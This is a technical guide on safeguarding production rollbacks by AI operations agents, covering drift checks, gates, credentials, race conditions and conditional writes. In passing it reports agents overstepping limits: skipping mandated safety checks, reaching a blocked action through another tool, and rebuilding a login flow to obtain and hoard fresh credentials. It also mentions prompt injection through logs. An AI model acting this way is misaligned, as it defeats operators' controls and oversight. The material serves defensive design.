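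### Terraform's refresh-only plan

The command `terraform plan -refresh-only` compares Terraform's state file (R) with production (L) without planning any change to production. It reads each object in the state file from the cloud and lists what has changed outside Terraform. It doesn't compare production with a target state, so it can show that someone has raised a limit but not whether the next action would lower it again.

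An ordinary plan contains all three values unless someone has turned off the refresh. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes how to save a plan and convert it to JSON. In the output, `resource_drift` lists the differences between the saved state and production, and `resource_changes` lists the changes Terraform plans to make. For the server tag that someone changed from "v1" to "v2" by hand, `resource_drift` would show "v1" becoming "v2", and `resource_changes` would show "v2" becoming "v1". A program can detect drift that the plan would erase by comparing the two lists property by property. A third section, `relevant_attributes`, helps it identify which drift affected the plan.

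Giving the agent the plan as ordinary text works less well. Yang and colleagues found that a Terraform plan misleads language models because it presents the manual change as something to undo. It also contains many values that are unknown until Terraform makes the change, which lengthen it without adding information. They gave their own agent a shorter report that lists only the drifted resources and where each appears in the configuration files.

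Applying a refresh-only plan is riskier than creating one because it overwrites the state file with the live values, though it leaves production alone. In HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation*, the user renames a server in the web console, applies a refresh-only plan and then updates the configuration to the new name, so production, the state file and the configuration all agree. Suppose an agent does the same with the server tag but stops before updating the configuration. The state file and production now both have "v2", but the configuration still has "v1". The next plan will list a change from "v2" to "v1" and no drift, so the check will classify the removal of someone's manual work as an intended change.

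An agent meant only to check production should therefore be able to create refresh-only plans but not apply them. It is also safer to take R from a copy of the state file saved at the last deployment, because a later refresh can't alter that copy.

### Differences that are expected

Some drift is normal. Automatic scaling, for example, changes the number of running copies. A check that raised an alarm whenever that number differed from the record would stop nearly every rollback of a busy service, and engineers would soon switch it off.

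A difference between production and the pipeline records may still be unsafe to overwrite. Flux regularly resets a Kubernetes cluster to match the descriptions in a Git repository. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster where the repository specified many more copies of a service than the autoscaler set. Each time Flux ran, it raised the number of copies, and the cluster ran out of room and added a server. The autoscaler then lowered the number, and the cluster removed the server. This cycle repeated at every interval until it became a serious incident.

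For expected drift, the check should therefore skip the alarm but still confirm that the action won't change the property. Flux now lets engineers list individual fields for it to ignore, such as the number of copies, while it keeps correcting the image and other settings. Previously, they had to exempt the whole resource or turn off drift correction for a group of resources. AWS's drift-aware change sets have a similar exception for properties that AWS manages, such as those changed by automatic scaling and minor database upgrades, and they list the drift they ignore. But the exception applies only if the new template leaves the property as it was. If versions 42 and 43 specified different capacities, a rollback would overwrite the live capacity.

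AWS's user guide calls this list `ResourceDriftIgnoredProperties`, but its API reference calls it `ResourceDriftIgnoredAttributes`, so a program that reads the list should handle both names.

The older remedy, deleting the number of copies from the description file, can reduce a running service to one copy. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this happens if engineers delete the number before the autoscaler has first set the field, because the service then drops to the default of one. A missing value in the target can therefore still change production, so the check should enter the default as T.

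Ignoring a field also hides mistakes in it. If the number of copies is on Flux's ignore list and no other program has claimed the field, Flux keeps whatever value it finds, even one someone typed by hand, so the coffee accident would go unnoticed. Comparing the live number with the range the autoscaler may use is better. If that range is 1 to 10, 7 copies need no explanation but 0 copies do. Ignore rules should also name the resource they apply to, because a Flux rule that doesn't name one covers every resource in the group.

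### Who made the change, and when

The comparison can show that the checkout service is running image C, but not where image C came from. Audit logs can often show that. The web console, the command line and Terraform all send requests to the cloud provider's programming interface, so a log of those requests includes changes that bypassed the pipeline. AWS's log is CloudTrail, and Microsoft, Google and Alibaba have equivalents. Yang and colleagues built their drift detection on these logs.

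The raw logs are hard to read because they include read-only requests, repeated attempts at the same change, and resources that someone created and later deleted. Yang and colleagues first discard the read-only requests and keep only the final successful attempt at each change. Then they group the remaining entries by resource and reduce each group to its lasting effect. If someone created a server and later adjusted it, only the creation remains, because the current settings can come from the server itself. If someone attached a disk and then detached it, the two entries cancel out.

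For a rollback, the check can narrow the search further to entries for the items on its list, made since the last recorded deployment by accounts other than the pipeline's own. If the engineer worked through the cloud's interface, two entries from 11:00 would remain, one for the image and one for the request limit, both under the engineer's account. They would record the change missing from the pipeline's history and identify someone who can explain what image C is for.

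Kubernetes also keeps a smaller record with each object, showing which program set which fields and when. Engineers may overlook it because the standard command for displaying an object omits it unless they add `--show-managed-fields`. Each entry usually includes a tool's name, such as `kubectl`, so engineers can tell an autoscaler's change from a manual one, but it may not show who ran the command.

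Neither record can replace the live reading. Cloud logs can list events out of order, as Yang and colleagues warn, so the last entry for a setting may not be its current value. If an engineer logs in to a server and edits a file there, the edit may not appear in the cloud's log. The check should therefore take L from production and use the logs only to explain a difference it has already found.

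## Where the check belongs

A comparison protects the engineer's hotfix only if it runs before the rollback and a failed comparison stops the rollback. A team can put it in the agent's instructions, the tool the agent calls, the pipeline, production's own interface, or a continuous scan. The choice affects what data the comparison can use and how easily the agent can bypass it.

### An instruction to the agent

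The quickest way to add a check is to tell the agent to compare the running image and settings with the deployment history before any rollback. The instruction takes minutes to write, and each check adds only a few tool calls. The agent can also search more widely than a fixed program could, including tickets and chat messages about a hotfix. But the agent decides when to read the live state. It may read the image at the start of an investigation, spend 20 minutes on logs and then roll back without checking whether the image has changed.

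The agent may also skip the check. Microsoft's account of its SRE Agent's first year in production describes an agent instructed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. Checks are likely to become difficult to complete during an incident, when the systems they read from may be failing too.

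Text that the agent reads can also lead it to disregard its instructions. An attacker who can write to a log can put a command there, and Microsoft's engineers assume that some agent will eventually obey such a command. An instruction is still useful because it may lead the agent to find the hotfix before it decides on a rollback, but it shouldn't be the only thing protecting the hotfix.

### The tool that performs the rollback

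A team can give the agent a single rollback tool that accepts a service and a version number, instead of a general command line. The tool's code compares production against the pipeline records and rolls back only if the check passes. The agent can't skip a step because ordinary code runs them all.

The tool gets the target from the request and can check both the pipeline record and production seconds before acting. The checkout rollback has two items, so the comparison needs only a few queries. Most of the work is in writing and maintaining the tools, since one that handles Helm rollbacks won't cover a Terraform change.

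The agent may have other ways to make the change, though. Microsoft found that an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another that bypassed the check. If the checkout agent also has a command line with permission to change production, it can run `kubectl rollout undo` after the tool refuses. Strong pressure to clear the alert can lead it to do this without any bad intent.

The tool's code also has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. In Microsoft's first design, code written by the agent ran on the same machine as the controls over it, so the agent could read, change or stop those controls.

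### A gate in the pipeline

A gate is a step in the pipeline that a deployment must pass. It covers engineers and scripts as well as agents, provided they all deploy through the pipeline. The pipeline already has the recorded and target values but often lacks the live ones, so the team has to give the gate a way to read production. For example, the rollback feature in AWS CodePipeline chooses its target from the pipeline's own history, rerunning source versions that previously completed the pipeline successfully.

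Many gates use a policy engine, which can evaluate only the data it receives. The sample code by Baqar and colleagues returns "rollback" with a confidence of 1.0 as soon as performance measurements break a hard limit, which treats rollback as the safe choice. AWS's guidance for failed deployments also recommends rolling back before anyone knows whether the new version caused the problem. That makes sense if the record is right. A gate for the checkout service also needs the result of the three-way comparison.

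*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that existing policy engines suit agents badly because they judge one request at a time, keep no record of the session and answer only "allow" or "deny". The first two limits matter little for a rollback, because one request can include everything needed to compare production with the pipeline records. The third matters more, since an agent that only gets a "deny" may try again another way. Tallam proposes further outcomes, such as pausing or escalating to a person, and would let an action proceed only if every control that applies to it allows it.

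Some newer engines keep a history of the session. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes rules that use this history in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. The rules run at a gateway outside the agent's code, and the agent can't see them. A team could use one to require a comparison of production against pipeline records before each rollback. The rule would also have to check the result, or an agent could satisfy it by running the comparison and ignoring what it found.

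Tallam's test implementation needed less than ten microseconds per decision, far less than a single query to production takes. Queue delays can be a bigger problem. If the gate reads production and the job then waits ten minutes for a free machine, the reading is ten minutes old when the rollback starts. The gate should therefore be the last step before deployment.

### Production's own interface

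Every change made through Kubernetes or a cloud provider goes through an API, whether it comes from an agent's tool, a command line or an engineer's laptop. A check at the API covers all of these routes and uses the most current values. Kubernetes' server-side apply does its checking there, and Kubernetes can also call a company's own checking program before it accepts a change. Conditional writes, which the next section explains, are also checked at the API.

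The interface usually lacks the pipeline's record. It can detect that a change would lower the request limit from 200 to 50, but not that the pipeline had set it to 50, unless the request or the checking program supplies that value. Kubernetes also checks changes against its stored description of the service, which can differ from what the containers are running.

A lock is a cruder protection that needs no record. An owner can put a read-only lock on an Azure resource, which stops Microsoft's agent from modifying it, whatever the agent's permissions. If the checkout service ran on Azure, the engineer could have locked it in seconds at 11:00. But people forget to add locks during an incident, and they forget to remove them afterwards.

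Mistakes do the most damage here, because the check applies to everyone's changes, including emergency repairs. If the checking program crashes, production either refuses every change or accepts every change, and the team has to choose which in advance.

### A scan that runs all the time

A scheduled scan compares recorded state with live state across the whole system. Microsoft lists this kind of drift detection among the ready-made uses of its SRE Agent. Because nobody has planned an action yet, the scan has no target state and can't show whether a rollback would erase the checkout hotfix.

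An hourly scan at half past would at least report the hotfix at 11:30, while the engineer still remembers it. If someone then added the hotfix to the record, the agent would see the right history at 14:00. But the scan wouldn't report a hotfix made at 13:45 until 14:30, so a clean result doesn't show that a rollback is safe.

Scans also use the most queries. Reading 3,000 resources one after another at 0.3 seconds each takes 15 minutes. The scan may also use up a query allowance that engineers need during an incident.

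| Place | What it can compare | Age of the live reading | Can the agent skip it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Anything the agent can read | Seconds to hours, as the agent chooses | Yes | A few tool calls |
| Rollback tool | Recorded, live and target state | Seconds | Only if it has another route to production | One tool for each kind of action |
| Pipeline gate | Recorded and target state, and live state if the team adds a reader | Seconds, or longer if the job waits in a queue | Only if it can bypass the pipeline or edit the gate | A delay for every deployment |
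| Production interface | Live and target state, and recorded state if something supplies it | None, for the values the interface stores | Only if it can force the change or switch off the check | Faults and false alarms affect everyone |
| Continuous scan | Recorded and live state | Up to the time between scans | Yes, because the scan blocks nothing | Constant queries |

### Separate credentials

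The tool and the gate restrict the agent only if it has no other credentials for changing production. A simple arrangement is to give the agent read-only access and reserve write access for the deployment job that runs after the gate. If the agent tries `kubectl rollout undo` on its own, Kubernetes rejects the command because the agent's account lacks permission.

AWS likewise recommends read-only permissions for its agent's ordinary role. Customers who want the agent to make changes register a second role, and AWS supplies a ready-made policy for it. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, found that this policy permits nearly everything except managing accounts and identities.

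After a person approves an action, AWS issues the agent temporary credentials for only that operation on that resource, and only if the operation is on a list that AWS maintains. In Takayama's test, the agent couldn't restore a deleted firewall rule because the operation wasn't on the list, even though the role allowed it. The agent did add a missing network route after approval.

Microsoft now keeps real credentials away from its agent. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the agent's environment exchanges it for a credential that works for one call, one destination and one operation. Microsoft made this change after a test in which the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that supplied its credentials, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later use. Withholding credentials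 is therefore not enough if the agent can get them by asking.

Microsoft's product also has an official way for the agent to ask for more access. When the agent lacks permission for a command, an administrator can click "Grant permissions", and the agent runs the command with the administrator's access. During an incident, one click could give the agent the write access that the team had withheld. To prevent this, the administrators' everyday accounts should also lack direct write access to the checkout service.

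Narrow credentials can't replace the comparison between production and the pipeline records. Even a credential that only permits rolling the checkout service back to version 42 would let the agent erase image C.

### Who may change the rules

An agent that can't bypass a gate may still be able to rewrite it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes data-plane authority, which covers local interventions such as writing a patch or rerunning a test, from control-plane authority, which covers changes to the pipeline's rules, including its configuration, approval gates and rollback thresholds.

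They found no system that lets an agent change those rules without human approval. They also found that safety came mainly from controls around the agent, such as code reviews, repository permissions and policy gates. None of the systems had built-in safety constraints that worked independently of these controls, and none used formal verification (mathematical proof) of what the agent does. If the controls miss an unsafe action, nothing built into the agent will reliably stop it. The paper is a selection of examples rather than a systematic review, and it relies partly on vendors' public documents, so it can't rule out exceptions.

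Rolling back one service can do far more harm than rerunning a test, but it is still closer to a local intervention than to a rule change, so confining an agent to the data plane wouldn't protect the checkout hotfix. The distinction between local interventions and rule changes is more useful for protecting the consistency check itself, which has its own rules, including the list of differences it ignores. An agent that can add the request limit to that list can get its rollback past half of the check without touching production. The rules should therefore be in a repository that the agent can read but not change.

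Barnes and colleagues also warn that authority can grow in small steps that each seem reasonable. AWS's *Document history* lists expanded agent actions for GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps from 20 November 2026. Teams often keep their pipeline definitions on these services, so anyone who enables the new actions should first check whether they let the agent edit those files.

AWS has since begun to offer formal verification through AWS Greenlight, which entered preview on 1 December. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), the service turns a company's guidelines into strict rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that the company's agents will stay within them. In principle, a team could use such a proof to show that no rollback goes ahead without a passing comparison. The comparison could still be wrong, for example if it read the wrong account.

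### What commercial agents do in late 2026

AWS's agent can't roll anything back without approval. It has been able to change customers' systems since 25 August 2026, and its documentation has covered running a repair plan one stage at a time since 2 December. For each action, AWS shows the approver the exact operation, the resource and the steps for undoing it. The agent also checks that the action is safe to apply, but AWS's feature page doesn't mention comparing anything with the pipeline's record.

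Microsoft's agent can roll back without approval if the customer allows it, and the default has become more permissive. In March 2026, Microsoft set new incident response plans to Review mode, in which the agent waits for approval, and a global setting could impose that mode on every plan. By June, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, new plans started in Autonomous mode, and the global setting applied only to plans without their own mode. The same page still recommends Review mode for production incidents. Microsoft's engineers, however, describe a production boundary at which every change needs a person's approval. Customers should therefore check each plan's settings rather than assume either behavior.

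Review mode shows an approval button only for operations on Azure's infrastructure. The agent can also start a GitHub workflow, and if that workflow deploys an old version, the approval button might not appear. A team can test this and add its own check before specific tools run.

Both agents can read live state, but neither company describes a step that compares it with the record before a rollback. Microsoft's published sequence is to diagnose the problem, choose an action, check permissions, carry out or propose the action, and verify the result. AWS's agent, like Microsoft's, refuses to delete resources, even after a person has approved the deletion. This refusal wouldn't protect image C, because a rollback replaces the image without deleting any resource.

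Microsoft is building something closer to a consistency check. A separate guard will score each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence for it is current and confirmed by another source. The checkout rollback should score poorly on the last point, since its only evidence of what is running is the deployment history. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design.

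Until such a guard exists, companies decide how much freedom to give an agent mostly from its track record. Microsoft suggests watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automating the kinds that people always approve. Baqar and colleagues would let an agent roll back small canaries without approval after 50 actions with 90% agreement from approvers. But approvers who see the same history as the agent will agree with it about a rollback that erases a hotfix. Even if they caught every such rollback, an agent that proposed one in every ten rollbacks could still reach 90% agreement and qualify.

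### One rollback request, step by step

A layered design for the checkout service can use several of the five places together. The agent requests the rollback at 14:02:

| Step | Who acts | Data passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent calls the rollback tool | Service `checkout`, target version 42, the alert's number and the agent's reason |
| 2 | The tool reads the pipeline's record | Recorded: image B, limit 50. Target: image A, limit 50 |
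| 3 | The tool reads production | Live: image C in every container, limit 200, and the time of the reading |
| 4 | The tool sends the comparison to the policy engine at the pipeline gate | All three values for each item |
| 5 | The policy engine applies its rule | "Not allowed", with the two items that failed |
| 6 | The tool reports the refusal to the agent and the engineer on call | The same two items, with all their values |

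The agent supplies only the request. It can't send a comparison of its own, because the gate accepts them only from the tool. In step 4, the gate receives this (a real system would use digests in place of the letters):

```json
{
  "service": "checkout",
  "target_version": 42,
  "read_at": "14:02:10",
  "items": [
    {"name": "image", "recorded": "B", "live": "C",
     "target": "A", "read_ok": true},
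    {"name": "request_limit", "recorded": 50, "live": 200,
     "target": 50, "read_ok": true}
  ]
}
```

The rule below is in Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. An item is safe if the live value equals the recorded value or the target value:

```rego
package rollback

default allow := false

allow if {
    count(input.items) > 0
    count(blocked) == 0
}

blocked contains item if {
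    some item in input.items
    not safe(item)
}

safe(item) if {
    item.read_ok == true
    item.live == item.recorded
}

safe(item) if {
    item.read_ok == true
    item.live == item.target
}
```

Both checkout items end up in `blocked`, so `allow` stays false. The rule doesn't use the agent's confidence. It counts the items because an empty comparison has no blocked items and would otherwise pass. It checks `read_ok` because a tool that writes "null" for every value it can't read might otherwise produce two equal nulls, which would count as a match. The rule can't detect an item that the tool left out, so the list of items needs its own tests.

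If the engineer had changed nothing at 11:00, the live values would be image B and a limit of 50, and the rule would allow the rollback. The deployment job, which has the only write access, would then install image A. It would also send production the values it expected to replace, so that production could reject the rollback if someone had changed them in the meantime.

### What the agent is still good for

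The refusal shows the engineer on call that production is running image C, but not why. Finding the reason means searching logs, tickets and messages, which agents do quickly. The checkout agent can look up who changed the service at 11:00, search for tickets from around that time and, if the code is available, compare image C's with image B's. It might find a complaint about double charging from 10:40 and the engineer's name in the audit log.

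The agent can then write a short message for the engineer on call. The message should begin with the rollback's effect, which would be to replace image C with image A and cut the limit from 200 to 50. It should then give the probable reason for the hotfix, the evidence for that reason and the name of the person to ask. The tool should insert the recorded, live and target values itself, so a mistake in the agent's summary can't change them.

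The agent's explanation shouldn't change the rule. An agent might decide that image C was a forgotten experiment. Even if that is usually a good guess, a person should confirm it before the rollback erases the image.

When the tool compares configuration settings, it should give the agent only the result, "same" or "different", for secret settings such as passwords. Otherwise, the agent could expose them. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's secret in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it.

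## Keeping the check valid until the action runs

For the 14:02 rollback request, the tool read production at 14:02:10, so its comparison misses any later change. Suppose the engineer installs image C on the checkout service by hand at 14:07 instead of 11:00. At 14:02 production still matches the record, so the check passes and the rollback waits for a person's approval. The approver is busy with the same incident and doesn't approve it until 14:12. The rollback then erases the hotfix, although the comparison was correct when the tool made it.

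The check-to-action gap is the time between reading live state and acting on it. Security researchers call the resulting fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. They have studied it since at least the 1990s in programs that check a file's permissions and then open the file, where an attacker can swap the file between the two steps.

### How likely a change is during the gap

An ordinary script can read a value and write a new one within milliseconds. An agent is slower because its language model has to read each result and decide what to do next. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, and an investigation takes many steps. A dedicated rollback tool avoids this delay, but waiting for approval can add minutes or hours.

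The chance that at least one change arrives during the gap is

P = 1 − e^(−rate × gap)

where e is about 2.718. To see why, divide the gap into many short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is small: the rate times the slice's length. The chance that every slice passes without a change multiplies out to e^(−rate × gap), and P is what remains.

| Gap | Six changes an hour (during an incident) | One change a day (a quiet period) |
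|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 0.07% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 4% |

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Neither assumption holds in real incidents, where one failed repair quickly leads to another, and a team may agree to change nothing while it waits for a rollback. The figures are therefore rough, but a team should still use its rate of change during incidents, which it can count from old audit logs. The rate on a quiet day would be far too low, because the alert that starts the agent also wakes the engineers.

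Only changes to the items on the rollback's list matter. If one in three changes during the incident affects the checkout service's image or request limit, such changes happen twice an hour on average, and the chance of one during a ten-minute gap is 28% rather than 63%.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, failed in northern Virginia because ordinary automation acted on an outdated check, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. No AI agent was involved.

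Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic at each of DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers connect to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. That night, events went as follows:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then started updating the endpoints one by one.
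2. It met unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and wrote its old plan over the new one. It didn't repeat the check from step 1.
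6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the endpoint.

From 11:48 pm, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in the region got an empty answer. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the cause at 12:38 am and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but problems in other AWS services lasted until the afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

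The first Enactor made the right comparison, but only once, before a long series of writes. Each write was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their plans at one endpoint, but the transaction evidently didn't require the new plan to be newer than the one it replaced. If it had, the write in step 5 would have failed. The clean-up needed its own condition, that a plan be out of use, because it chose plans by age. That condition alone would have left the endpoint with an outdated list of addresses instead of an empty one.

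A rollback across many servers can fail in the same way if the tool checks them all at the start and then spends twenty minutes changing them. The tool should check each server again just before changing it.

### Checking again just before acting

Two groups have tested how often agents act on outdated observations and whether a later check helps. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) used 66 tasks from an existing test suite in which agents handle e-mail, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. It labeled 56 of them vulnerable, meaning that one tool call reads something and a later call relies on it not having changed. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

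The first of three defenses rewrote the user's request to discourage such sequences, but this only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions and a monitor to watch for those pairs. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test suite's reference solutions, but only 14% in the sequences the agent produced. The third fused two calls into one tool, which cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

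With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to show much. The shorter gap between check and action is the more useful result, because at six changes an hour, a gap of 0.07 seconds leaves a 0.01% chance of a change. The poor detection rate matters less for rollbacks, because the team already knows that a rollback depends on an earlier reading and can fuse the two calls in advance.

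Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 while the agent is planning, but the price then rises to $700 and the agent buys the ticket anyway. All ten agents failed in every case where a price or other value changed, or where a code expired.

They then added a check to one of the agents. It recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning and stopped the action if there were any. The agent acted on outdated information in all 14 cases without the check, but in none of them with it, over ten runs each. Telling the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect.

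A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained because a browser cannot combine the check and the click into one step. When the researchers timed page changes to hit that gap, they succeeded in two or three of 1,000 attempts. The check also stopped actions for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement.

Some of the browser agents clicked on a screen position, so if a pop-up appeared there, they clicked it instead. Agents that selected a button by its identity mostly avoided this error. `kubectl rollout undo` without a revision number has the same weakness. If a colleague releases version 44 between the check and the rollback, the command reinstalls version 43, which the agent wanted to remove. The request should name the target by its digest.

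*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, including a rollback, on a database while other programs changed the same data. In one test, changes arrived at random, and the agents waited 0.3 seconds before acting. At the heaviest load, with mostly harmful changes, 66% of attempts without a check ended in an unsafe write. Reading the data again after the wait reduced unsafe writes to at most 0.2% at any load tested. But when the researchers forced a change between that reading and the write, 45.5% of trials were unsafe, the same as without any check.

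### Conditional writes

A conditional write removes the remaining gap between the check and the change. The caller sends the change together with the state it expects to replace, and the receiving system makes the change only if the current state matches. The system checks and writes in a single step, so no other change can come between them.

HTTP, the protocol that most cloud interfaces use, has a standard way to do this. When a program reads an object, the server also returns a tag for the object's current version. The program sends the tag back with its change in an `If-Match` header, and the server rejects the change with error 412 if the object has changed since. Akamai's *Concurrency control* describes the header as optional in the interface it documents, so programs that leave it out get no protection.

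In Kubernetes, the tag is called `resourceVersion`. If a request to replace an object carries an outdated `resourceVersion`, Kubernetes rejects it with the error "409 Conflict". In the example at the start of this section, the tool would have saved the version it read at 14:02. The engineer's work at 14:07 would have changed the live object's version, so Kubernetes would have rejected the rollback at 14:12.

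A patch, which changes only some of an object's fields, is conditional only if the caller makes it so. One format, JSON Patch, lets the caller test individual values first. This patch installs image A only if image B is still in place:

```json
[
  {"op": "test",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
   "value": "B"},
  {"op": "replace",
   "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
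   "value": "A"}
]
```

According to Kubernetes' *delete options*, a caller can make a deletion conditional on the object's version or unique ID. The ID condition prevents the request from deleting a new object that someone has created under the old one's name.

Testing individual values causes fewer false alarms than testing the version, because the version changes with any update to the object, including the autoscaler's. Zheng and colleagues' version check blocked 80% of the operations when the other program's change was harmless. Checking only the relevant facts blocked none of these operations. Neither check allowed an unsafe write as long as the list of facts was complete.

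Completing that list is the hard part. In the paper's test, a rollback requires an unhealthy release and general conditions such as permission. The checkout service is still unhealthy at 14:12, so those conditions would let the rollback erase image C. A condition that protects a hotfix has to include the values the rollback will overwrite.

The tool should also store the expected version itself instead of relying on the agent to repeat it. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the agent wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When they used the number the software had saved when it read the data, none did. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and the wrong number sometimes happened to match the object's new version. Llama-3.2-3B wrote a different number in 36.5% of its requests. The Qwen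 and Gemma models copied the number correctly, but saving it in the tool works with any model.

After a refusal, the rollback tool also has to repeat the three-way comparison before it retries, and ask for approval again if the values have changed. http.dev's *If-Match* advises programs that receive error 412 to fetch the object again, reapply their change and send it with the new tag. A rollback tool that does this automatically will erase the hotfix on its second attempt, because it now has the tag for image C.

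The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in situations where no retry was safe. When the models received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried 48.2% of the time. When they received the condition that had failed and its current value, they retried 1.6% of the time.

Conditional writes also protect against data that was already out of date when the program read it. Setting `resourceVersion` to "0" in a Kubernetes read request allows the response to contain data of any age. This is faster, but it may return an older version than one the program has already seen. A request for a single object that leaves `resourceVersion` unset returns the latest stored data.

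### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform lets an engineer save a plan, have someone review it and apply it later. It refuses some outdated plans, but it identifies them by checking the state file. According to an answer in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each state file has an ID for its history and a serial number that rises with every new version. Terraform stores both in the plan and applies the plan only if both exactly match the latest state file.

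This protects against other Terraform runs, but it doesn't protect a hotfix, because manual changes to production don't update the state file. *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) demonstrates this with a saved plan to change a server from size "micro" to "medium". Before applying the plan, the tester changed the server to "small" by hand. Terraform accepted the plan and overwrote the manual change without a warning.

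Terraform often can't do better. According to a reply in *What will happen between - Terraform plan and Terraform Apply*, most of the interfaces it uses accept only new values and can't detect that the old ones have changed.

The gap between the check and the action can also be long. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, its hosted service discards a saved plan if another run changes the state first, and may discard one that nobody has confirmed within a few weeks. Until then, an approver can apply a plan based on a reading from days ago. CloudFormation's drift-aware previews can also go out of date, because the service reads the live state when it creates the change set.

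Running `terraform apply` without a saved plan makes Terraform read production again and create a new plan. With `-auto-approve`, it carries out that plan without waiting for anyone to confirm it. A team can therefore apply either an approved saved plan based on an old reading of production or a new plan that nobody has approved.

A tool can avoid both by creating a second plan after the approval and comparing it with the first. If the plans match, including any drift they list, the tool applies the second one at once, so only seconds pass between planning and applying. If they differ, the approver has to review the new plan. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests the same comparison for finding out why Terraform rejected a plan, since Terraform can reject one even when nothing meaningful has changed.

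### Locks, expiry and fencing tokens

A lock prevents changes during the gap by making everyone else wait. Terraform automatically locks its state file during any operation that could write to it, if the file's storage supports locking. HashiCorp's *State Locking* warns that forcing open a lock that someone else holds can leave several runs writing at once. The lock stops only other Terraform runs, so an engineer can still change the server in the web console.

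Locks on production, such as Azure's read-only lock, block more of the ways it can be changed. But an agent that held one while waiting ten minutes for approval would keep engineers from installing a hotfix during an incident. It is better for the agent to take the lock after approval, repeat the comparison, act, and release the lock within seconds.

If an agent crashes while holding a lock, nobody else can make a change, so locks usually expire after a set time. That time is hard to choose. During the DynamoDB outage, a system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases, a kind of expiring lock, because it needed DynamoDB to renew them. When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to set up again that they timed out before it could finish. Retries piled up until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines. The last leases were back at 5:28 am, three hours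 after DynamoDB recovered.

Expiry also creates a risk. Suppose the agent takes a five-minute lock on the checkout service and then stalls for six minutes. The lock expires, and the engineer takes it and installs image C. When the agent resumes, it has received no notice that the lock expired, so it carries out the rollback.

Fencing tokens prevent this. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it also issues a token numbered one higher than the last. The agent gets 7 and the engineer gets 8. Both must send their number with every change, and production stores the highest one it has received. After it receives the engineer's change with number 8, it rejects the agent's rollback, which has number 7.

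This works only if the system that receives the changes compares the numbers, and if every route to production sends one. An engineer who skips the lock in an emergency has no number, so production must either reject the hotfix or accept changes without protection. AWS's DNS plans were already ordered by age, and that order would have worked as a fencing token if each endpoint had rejected any plan older than its current one.

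### Actions that span several systems

All these methods work best when one system holds all the relevant state. If the checkout service's image and request limit are in two Kubernetes objects, the rollback needs two conditional writes, because Kubernetes can't change several objects in one transaction. The first write could install image A, and the second could fail because someone has just raised the limit. The service would then run image A with a limit of 200, a combination nobody has tested.

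The simplest solution is to keep the image and its settings in the same object, so a single condition covers both. That isn't possible across a payments database, a feature-flag service and a cloud firewall, because they have separate interfaces and version numbers.

Zheng and colleagues tried to stop a program from deleting files that jobs were using. The list of jobs was in a separate table, so a condition on the file's own entry missed every new job. Adding a search of the job table caught jobs that were already listed, but it missed a job in all 100 trials where another program was adding one at that moment. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it requires changing every program that can add a job, which a company can do with its own software but rarely with a cloud provider's.

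Permissions checked in a separate system have the same weakness. In the same tests, 9.1% of trials ended in an unsafe write because someone withdrew the permission between the check and the change.

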